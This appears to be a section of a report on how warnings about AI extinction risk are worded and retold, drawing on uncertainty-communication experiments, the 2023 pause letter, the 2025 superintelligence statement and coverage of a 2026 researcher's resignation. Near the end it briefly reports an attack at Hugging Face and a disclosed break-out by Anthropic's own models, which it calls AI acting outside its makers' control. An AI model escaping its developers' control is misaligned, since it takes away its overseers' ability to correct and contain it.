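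The wording of a probability also suggests how to react to it. "There is a small chance that AI kills everyone" and "AI will very probably not kill everyone" can both describe a 5% risk, but the first encourages precautions while the second reassures. Adding "about 5%" to either sentence doesn't remove the slant, but it lets readers check the wording against a number.

### The year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. In one of the two endings, they kill almost everyone in 2030. The year in the title is therefore the date of the turning point, not of extinction.

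A note later added to the AI 2027 website explains that 2027 had been the authors' modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028. They therefore did not think that 2027 was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

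The title *AI 2027* has no room for this caveat, and others took the year as the prediction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2027 in a table of experts' forecasts for human-level AI and cites *AI 2027* as the source. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that people who name a forecast after 2027 and then move to 2030 should change the name. In January 2026, after a further revision, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", in which "delays" makes the forecast sound like a schedule that Kokotajlo controls.

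Forecasters ought to revise their estimates when evidence comes in, and defending 2027 for the sake of the title would have been worse. It was also too early to declare the scenario refuted. By September 2026, Axios was describing leaps within a single year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research, the process that drives the scenario. Krishnan's complaint is fairer as criticism of the title. A short name with a year in it probably helped the scenario reach busy people, including Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read it, but having the year in the title also let critics treat an ordinary revision as a failed prediction.

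Dates are also less reliable than they seem, because they depend on how the question is phrased. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others for the probability that this would happen by given years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. A campaign that uses a date can make it less misleading by attaching a probability and saying what is supposed to happen by then, as in "a 50% chance of AI that can do all AI research by 2030".

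## Adding caveats, conditions and disclaimers

A range or a date limits what a warning claims, but most warnings need other caveats too. Campaigners often hesitate to add them for fear of sounding unsure. Experiments on topics other than AI risk suggest that this fear is exaggerated, at least for people who see the caveats. Many people never will, because reporters, editors and AI summaries cut them, but a warning still needs caveats so that it doesn't mislead people who read all of it.

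### Stating uncertainty without losing trust

A caveat is supposed to make people less sure of a claim, but campaigners worry that it will also make them stop trusting the speaker.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one number, such as how many people were unemployed in the United Kingdom or how many tigers were left in India. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The last group saw the number with a statement that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table shows each group's average ratings, where higher means more.

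| What people read | Uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03. Verbal statements lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

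Some of that loss is desirable. Someone who learns that a number is uncertain should rely on it less, and AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the experiments rightly treats this as the intended result. A caveat that nobody notices is a worse failure. Putting "estimated" before an unemployment figure, or "around" before a migration figure, did not make people see the number as more uncertain. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about it. Those who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Those who saw only "an estimated 3.9%" did not differ significantly from those who saw the bare figure. A single hedging word may therefore protect a writer from critics without making most readers aware of the uncertainty.

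The pattern held in a much larger study. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, vague statements that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both the number and the source.

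These results may not apply to AI risk. The experiments used facts about the present or recent past, often with fairly narrow ranges, whereas a warning about extinction is a forecast, and published estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Readers who saw that range would mainly learn that experts disagree enormously, and people seem to react worse to disagreement than to a margin of error.

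### Gaps in knowledge and disagreement among experts

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, covered 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. They sorted the experiments by type of uncertainty, and in a warning about AI their four types might look like this:

- Technical: "The risk is between 5% and 20%."
- Deficient: "Nobody has tried this method of control on a system smarter than people."
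- Consensus: "Leading researchers disagree about the risk."
- Scientific: "This is the best estimate today, but later research may change it."

Disagreement (the consensus type) had the worst results. Gustafson and Rice list negative effects in 17 of the 48 publications they reviewed and report finding no positive ones. They also report that technical uncertainty never had a negative effect and that admitted gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. Researchers had rarely studied the scientific type.

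The review's table contains an exception to each of the absolute claims. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, technical uncertainty made an agency seem more honest but less expert, and in a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. The count of 17 also makes disagreement look more harmful than it is. In several of those publications, the negative effect was that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is a correct understanding of a message saying that scientists disagree.

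Newer reviews, which pool effect sizes instead of counting results, find small effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement had a negative effect of 0.12. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had null results individually, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. However, most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, whereas the people who warn about AI are often well known and already have enemies.

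A campaign can't honestly hide the disagreement about AI, but it has some choice about how to describe it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, covers research in which sources lost more credibility when half the experts asserted a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the link was uncertain. A campaign can't claim that all AI experts agree the risk is uncertain, because Yudkowsky and LeCun are each nearly sure of opposite conclusions. But it can say what it thinks should be done given the disagreement. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a Canadian study in which people read conflicting views about a fictitious organism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended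 precautions. The message "Researchers disagree about the risk, so governments should test these systems before release" has the same form, but a marginal result is weak evidence that it would increase trust.

Reactions may also depend on what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that communicating uncertainty reduces people's trust in evidence that supports their existing beliefs. If so, caveats could reduce trust in a campaign among its own supporters, the people most likely to ask for the caveats to be dropped. But in the experiment on migration figures, van der Bles and colleagues found that people reacted to uncertainty the same way whatever their attitude to immigration.

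### Boredom and later corrections

Caveats don't seem to make news stories dull, which is another worry writers have. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments with 787 people. Gustafson and Rice record that the caveats made scientists seem less certain, as caveats should. Caveats don't seem to put editors off either, since *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found no sign that they reduced news coverage.

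A caveat may be most valuable when the claim turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented public health authority's announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Only some versions stated the uncertainty. The researchers concluded that stating the uncertainty protected the authority against a loss of trust when the findings changed. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a similar experiment in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Trust fell overall, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start. Anyone who forecasts a year for superintelligence will probably have to revise it, as Kokotajlo did, so this benefit is likely to matter for AI.

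Nobody seems to have run an experiment that adds or removes caveats in a warning about AI risk. The closest thing is Engagious' admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, but the firm did not test the admission separately. In a more careful experiment on a different subject, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income and labeled it as written by ChatGPT for about half of them. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on support for the policy. It is only a guess, but a caveat about AI risk might also make people doubt the claim without changing what they want the government to do.

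### The pause letter of March 2023

Two open letters show how journalists and critics treat conditions. One, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That sentence set the scope and minimum length of the pause, and the next paragraph added a disclaimer: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general".

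Headlines varied in how they reported these limits. The headline of Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, went on to mention a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I.", which kept the period and roughly the scope but turned a pause into a ban. The headlines of Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023), BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* and Semafor's report by Capelouto (2023), *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training*, gave no time limit or threshold. The articles were more accurate, and Axios even quoted the disclaimer. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* opened with a demand for "an urgent pause in research" and gave the limits in the next sentence.

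Some people took the Future of Life Institute's open letter as an attack on AI research in general. The institute denied this two days after the first headlines, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of misunderstanding" because some people thought it banned AI research.

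The organisers were partly to blame. They also wrote that companies should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", a condition with no time limit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. A careful reader could easily conclude that the pause would last longer than six months.

Several critics responded to the letter's limited demand. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objects that a six-month stop above the level of GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI and let its rivals catch up. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, held an online event called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", but LeCun argued there more broadly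 against slowing the progress of knowledge and science. That would be a strong reply to a call for a general halt in research, but it is weaker against a pause in training by a few laboratories, which would have let nearly all AI research continue. Other critics, including Gebru and Bender, objected to the letter's choice of harms, so the time limit made little difference to their argument.

Not all the signers meant the demand literally either. In 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the first hundred signers to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered thought AI was about to threaten humanity. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to have much effect, and a good number were mainly worried about how fast companies were racing each other. The people who replied may not be typical, but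 their answers suggest that if signers use a demand to express alarm, even a perfectly worded condition won't tell the public what they want.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In its next big campaign, the institute included the conditions in the demand itself. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement is a single sentence of 30 words, so anyone quoting it in full has to include the conditions.

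Headlines still rarely mentioned the conditions. *Fortune* ran O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), under a headline about a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world", although a subheading added that the ban would apply "unless some conditions are met". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) had a condition in its first sentence, but simplified it to "until that technology can be deployed safely", leaving out the requirements for scientific agreement and public support. Semafor's short report, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), mentioned no conditions.

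Like journalists, the institute itself shortened the demand. Its newsletter had the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, with the conditions further down. The omission may not have troubled the organisers much, because an unqualified "ban" still served their purpose. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence".

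Russell, who signed this statement too, added a disclaimer that went too far the other way. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote, describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But a prohibition is a ban, and safety measures alone can't supply the public's consent. People who came away thinking the statement called for a ban understood it better than people who relied on Russell's description, although they missed how the ban could end.

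Opponents can reasonably object that the statement does not say how much agreement counts as "broad scientific consensus" or who would judge it. It may also be impossible to show that superintelligence is safe without building it, in which case the conditional ban would last as long as an unconditional one. But opponents who accuse the signers of wanting to ban AI, or to forbid superintelligence whatever scientists learn, are not responding to the demand the signers made.

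### Saying what you do not mean

Speakers who use a disclaimer such as "We are not against all AI" have to mention the idea they are rejecting, and listeners may remember that idea better than the "not".

There is some evidence that a disclaimer can reinforce the idea it rejects. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about unfamiliar candidates. Denials such as "Bob Talbert Not Linked With Mafia" did less harm than accusations, but readers still tended to think somewhat worse of the person than after a neutral headline. In 2004 Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein found that what people remember depends on whether the rejected idea has a familiar opposite. People readily turn "not tidy" into "messy" and remember that. "Not adventurous" has no such opposite, so they are more likely to remember "adventurous" and forget the "not". "We don't want to ban all AI"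 has no familiar opposite either, so people may remember the ban and forget the "don't".

In a 2005 study, Ian Skurnik and colleagues told people that certain health claims were false and tested their memory three days later. Older adults misremembered 28% of the false claims as true if they had heard the warning once, and 40% if they had heard it three times.

Later researchers have mostly failed to find this kind of backfire. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested the case most like an unprompted disclaimer, where people first encounter a false claim by reading its correction. Results varied across three experiments with 1,718 people, but overall, people who had read a correction a week earlier believed the claim no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. An explicit disclaimer is therefore unlikely to make people believe what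 it denies. The experiments tested corrections of factual claims, though, and people may be more suspicious when speakers deny something about their own intentions.

A caveat may also lose its effect over time. In the sleeper effect, people read a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable author. The reason makes the message less persuasive at first, but over the following weeks its effect fades more than that of the arguments, and people end up more persuaded than they were just after reading.

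The sleeper effect, in which a message that people had reason to doubt becomes more persuasive over time, is real but hard to produce. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported seven experiments that failed to find it. In 1988 Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and two colleagues published 17 experiments, which found it reliably only when people noted the important arguments as they read, learned the reason to discount them afterwards, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the research in 2004 and found that the delayed increase in persuasion was small on average. It was larger when the reason for doubt came after the message, and when both the arguments and the reason had made a strong impression.

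Few people will read a warning about AI that attentively and then come across a strong reason to doubt it. The risk is greatest for an article that argues at length that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 and admits in its last line that the date is one researcher's guess. The effect matters little for most disclaimers, because statements like "We are not against all AI" or "We oppose violence" don't give readers a reason to doubt the claim.

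### When guardrail language does harm

People can also use true caveats to mislead. Tobacco companies spent decades stressing that the science on smoking was unsettled, and some opponents of climate policy did the same with global warming. Gustafson and Rice cite both as cases where people used uncertainty to misinform. An AI company could likewise describe every risk as "not yet fully understood" and argue for delaying safety rules on that basis while it keeps building AI.

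Admitting a problem may also make speakers feel free to behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A campaigner who adds "experts disagree" to a page may similarly feel entitled to exaggerate in the rest of it, although a caveat is not the same as disclosing a conflict of interest.

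Caution can also do harm, because people who hear that a danger is uncertain may treat this as a reason to carry on as before. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in 2007 that his colleagues' reluctance to state alarming conclusions had led them to understate the danger of rising seas. A warning such as "AI may pose serious risks, although much remains unknown" has the same weakness, because it includes no call to action and could never be proved wrong.

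A useful caveat makes the claim more specific. A speaker who says "The risk could be 1% or 20%" admits uncertainty about the size of the risk but still rules out some possibilities. The speaker can then be firm about the response by adding, "Even 1% is too high to go ahead without testing." That way, uncertainty about the size of the risk doesn't weaken the demand for testing.

### Rules for writing the limits

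No published study seems to have tested the following rules on warnings about AI risk. The evidence for them comes from other subjects and varies a lot in strength.

- Give a range instead of a vague statement that a figure is uncertain. This has the best support, from several experiments with thousands of people, but on current statistics and not on forecasts.
- Don't rely on one word such as "estimated" or "around" to convey uncertainty. Readers of unemployment and migration figures barely noticed such words.
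- State the uncertainty the first time you make a claim that you may have to revise. Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines support this.
- When you report that experts disagree, say what people should do in the meantime. Only the marginal result about tap water supports this directly.
- Say what you do want in place of what you don't. Research on how people remember negations supports this, but the failure to find a backfire means that a plain "not" is usually safe.
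- Put the limit inside the main sentence. This is mostly common sense. A reader can't finish the sentence without meeting the limit, and the person quoting it has to cut it deliberately. The coverage of the two open letters shows that headline writers will often cut it anyway.

Here is an invented warning that breaks most of these rules:

> Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and governments must stop it. There is some uncertainty about the risk. We are not calling for a ban on all AI.

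For a placard or headline, only the demand and its condition may fit:

> Ban superintelligence until scientists agree that we can control it.

This loses the harm and the likelihood, but nobody could mistake it for a call to ban all AI. An open letter has room for a range:

> Governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it. We estimate a 5% to 20% chance that it would otherwise cause human extinction by 2100.

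The range is invented, like the rest of the warning. It tells readers how unsure the signers are without a separate sentence about uncertainty. A speaker facing people who use AI every day, and who suspect that the campaign wants to take it away, could begin with them:

> You could keep the AI you use today. The ban would cover only AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, and it would end once scientists broadly agree that people can control such AI. Nobody knows exactly how likely a disaster is, so we should find out before anyone builds AI like that.

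This version is the longest and the hardest to quote, but it answers the audience's most likely objection without mentioning a ban on all AI.

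## What survives when the message is repeated

A campaign controls the wording of a warning only until others repeat it. Friends retell it from memory, press officers and reporters shorten it, and AI systems summarise it for people who never see the original. Researchers have studied these steps separately, mostly with news about health, chemicals and energy.

### Retelling from person to person

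A retelling chain is an experiment in which each person passes a message to the next. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of about ten people each about triclosan, an antibacterial agent in some soaps and toothpastes. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of its safety, then discussed it with the second person, who talked with the third, and so on.

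The researchers counted 61 separate pieces of information across all the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first conversation contained 30 pieces. Only 13 reached the second conversation and 3 reached the last, all of them distorted. People also introduced 7 new pieces, and 2 of those lasted to the end. Across the 15 chains, the losses were heaviest in the first two steps and then settled at about 20% per step. The chains also diverged, with one ending on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

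Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves imply that about 24% of the alarming statements were left by the tenth teller, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. Tellers who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to cut the reassuring parts and keep or add to the alarming ones, although this correlation was weak (0.25).

The sense of danger travelled better than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the listener's reaction with a simple formula:

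new opinion = old opinion + s × (message − old opinion)

Opinions are scored from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message is scored by the share of negative statements among those that took a side. Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their own opinion towards the message they heard (s ≈ 0.45). Someone who starts at 0.6 and hears a message that is 90% negative moves to 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.74, and then passes on a version influenced by that new opinion. In computer simulations, repeating this process made small leanings extreme, and like-minded groups ended up with the view they had started with, whatever the original message was.

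That last result comes from the simulations, and the real chains varied a great deal. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan, so their "old opinion" was their opinion of chemicals in food and cosmetics. If the result holds for AI, the same warning will become more frightening among people who already worry about AI and more reassuring among people who think the worry is hype. People who are frightened when they pass the warning on don't necessarily make this worse. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later experiment with the same six articles, found that people under acute stress amplified the risk less.

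Other experiments suggest that messages also drift towards the negative in general. In 2021 Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim reported ten experiments, with more than 11,000 participants in all, on what happens when people summarise news and others summarise the summaries. Opinions and interpretations, which tended to be negative, gradually replaced the facts. The researchers argue that tellers who think they know more than their listener feel they should explain what the news means, and use negativity to get attention. The negativity need not make the danger sound worse, because a teller who finds a warning silly can criticise the person who gave it.

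In a 2018 study, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills tested whether dread makes the drift worse. Their chains began with balanced information about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which few do. Messages became more negative as people passed them on, and the ones about nuclear power became the most negative. In some chains, a person near the end also received the original balanced text, but this did not reduce the bias. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a campaign shouldn't assume that a link to the full statement will correct a distorted version, especially when the subject is extinction. Knowing about the subject beforehand did make people less susceptible to the bias.

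### Press releases and newsrooms

Much of the exaggeration that journalists are often blamed for begins before they write the story. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues looked for three kinds of exaggeration by comparing 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories.

| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it if the release did | News stories that had it if the release did not |
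|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than in the journal article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These are correlations, and some findings may be easy for both press officers and reporters to misstate in the same way. But researchers usually see the press release about their work before it goes out, so they can correct it. Campaigns can also correct their announcements, newsletters and summaries, since they write them themselves.

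In a trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. They randomly assigned 312 health press releases from nine press offices to four groups and tracked 2,257 news stories. In one group, the headline and main claim were to match the strength of the evidence. In another, the releases were to carry an explicit caveat, such as a statement that the study could not show cause and effect. The third group was to get both changes, and the fourth neither.

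Most news stories left out the caveat even when the press release included one. Among stories based on releases assigned a caveat, 15% included one, compared with 10% of the other stories, and the difference was not statistically significant. Press offices did not always follow the assignment, so Adams and colleagues also compared releases by what they actually contained. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in practically none when it did not. This second comparison was not randomized, so the offices that chose to add caveats may have differed in other ways.

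Changing the main claim worked somewhat better. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the press release's headline and main claim did, and in 32% when they did not. When releases were compared by the group they were randomly assigned to, the gap was only 56% to 52%. Careful releases got about as much coverage as the others. This is a reason to put qualifiers such as "by 2100" or "until scientists agree" in the headline of a press release warning about AI, rather than later in the text.

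### AI summaries

Many people now get summaries from chatbots instead of newspapers, and chatbots can also leave out the limits on a claim. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published a comparison of 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for claims that had become broader, such as "the treatment was effective in this study" becoming "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people.

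Summaries were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies as when it contained only a request for a summary. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models were among the most faithful, so the problem isn't inevitable. A summary of the AI Impacts survey could overgeneralise by presenting the respondents' answers as the view of all AI researchers.

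In a broader test later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. That figure covers many faults besides missing caveats. Companies have also released several generations of models since both tests, so neither set of percentages describes the assistants people use in December 2026. But the problem may not have gone away, because the newer models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study tended to do worse than the older ones.

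AI systems may also preserve the alarming parts of a story when they retell it, as people do. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave GPT-3 stories from earlier retelling experiments and had it summarise its own summaries. Negative and threatening details tended to survive, much as they had when people retold the stories. GPT-3 is very old, but newer models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may show the same bias.

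### How the losses add up

As an invented example, suppose a press officer, a reporter and a reader retell a warning in turn, and a caveat has a 0.7 probability of surviving each retelling. The chance that it survives all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the reporter keeps only 20% of caveats, as in the trial by Adams and colleagues, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 10%.

This calculation assumes that every caveat is equally likely to be dropped. Suppose instead that seven out of ten caveats are built into the main sentence so that nobody can cut them, and the other three disappear at the first retelling. Then 70% of the caveats still survive the first retelling, but the same 70% also survive the third. Making a limit hard to remove therefore helps a campaign much more when its message is retold many times than when it is retold once.

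### What happened to Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The first post accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A later one made headlines for saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

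The opening post passed 150 million views within two days, but Coxon's famous sentence was in the follow-up post, which fewer people saw. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows the follow-up with 24.1 million views. A reply by Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10%, displayed Coxon's sentence underneath and is shown with 40.2 million. More people may have read the sentence under Hubinger's endorsement or in a headline than in Coxon's own post.

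The sentence has a harm (everyone dies), a hedge ("could"), a date and a group of people who hold the belief. Retellings treated these parts differently:

- Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, softened it. In this version, "some" of those working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade.
- Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) kept the harm, the hedge and the date in its headline but left out the people who build AI, so the belief became Coxon's own warning.
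- Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, had the same change in the headline, though the article quoted the sentence in full. Another version of the headline dropped the year as well.
- Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, a hostile reply, dropped the hedge. Hamiel has Coxon suggesting that "we are on a collision course with human extinction, and soon".
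- Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, a sympathetic retelling, added a claim that the companies' leaders "are not doing anything about it". Coxon had not called the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took care to explain. He had called it inadequate to the pressure the companies are under.

These examples are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each change was. But "could" and the date survived better than caveats did in the health-news trial, probably because they are part of the sentence and take up little room. Headline writers did cut the words saying who held the belief. A reporter could have checked the original claim by asking people at AI companies what they believe, but nobody can look up whether AI could kill everyone by 2030.

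Coxon's own wording caused some of the trouble, because "the people building AI" could mean all of them, most of them or a worried minority. Alex Turner, who had recently left Google DeepMind, agreed with Coxon but wrote "many researchers", which is easier to defend. Hubinger said Coxon was correct but gave a probability for the next ten years, so he confirmed the danger but not the date. In its full headline, Zeteo said nine experts were warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

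Some critics answered a stronger claim than the one Coxon had made. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job", but Coxon had said only "could" and was reporting other people's beliefs as well as his own. Marcus (2026) was more careful in the article than in its headline, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus thought the extinction scenario absurd but accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies commonly think. Others criticized Coxon himself, as Melumad and colleagues' work would suggest. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described the warning that came with his resignation as "a loud prophecy of doom".

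The demand almost disappeared when the message was repeated. Forlini complained that Coxon does not say what anyone should do, apart from an appeal to fellow researchers. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that goes through the thread, quotes Coxon as writing in the sixth post that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This is vague, and Forlini was right that it gives a legislator little to work with. It is still a possible, time-limited demand, and it came five posts below the one that most people saw.

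Details about Coxon changed too. He had written that he spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI according to Marcus, but Fortune's headline referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent all three at Anthropic. Marcus also complained of false claims about how short Coxon's time at Anthropic had been, and suspected that some came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Fortune wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

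### Why this warning spread so far

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's opening post had 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times Leike's figure.

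One explanation is that the public was already alarmed. Lichtenberg points to opposition to data centers, which polls show became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's post appeared. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. But alarm about extinction specifically was not new. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, four months before Sharma resigned, a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. If that alarm was enough, Sharma's post should have done much better.

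A recent incident fits the timing more closely. The Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026, after Leike and Sharma resigned and before Coxon did. Anthropic also disclosed a similar break-out by its own models, and its disclosure and OpenAI's came about a week apart. These incidents gave people a concrete example of AI acting outside its makers' control. They can't be the whole explanation either, because an open letter later that July had far less effect. Over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. However, the letter was a policy request, which makes a much less striking headline than a man resigning over fears about the end of the world.

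Paddo argues that colleagues' support was decisive, because a resignation is one person's claim until people still inside the company confirm it. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the first post, early enough to help it spread. Much of the other support came later. Anna Wang of Anthropic posted about 16 hours after Coxon. Amodei said on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but by then the post already had nearly all of its views. Some of the support was probably a result of the attention, since people also reply to posts because they are already spreading.

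Publicity also helped. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert adds that Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Both writers treat the arrangement with the newspaper as normal practice. Arranged coverage can help a post spread early, but campaigns often arrange coverage and get far fewer than 100 million views.

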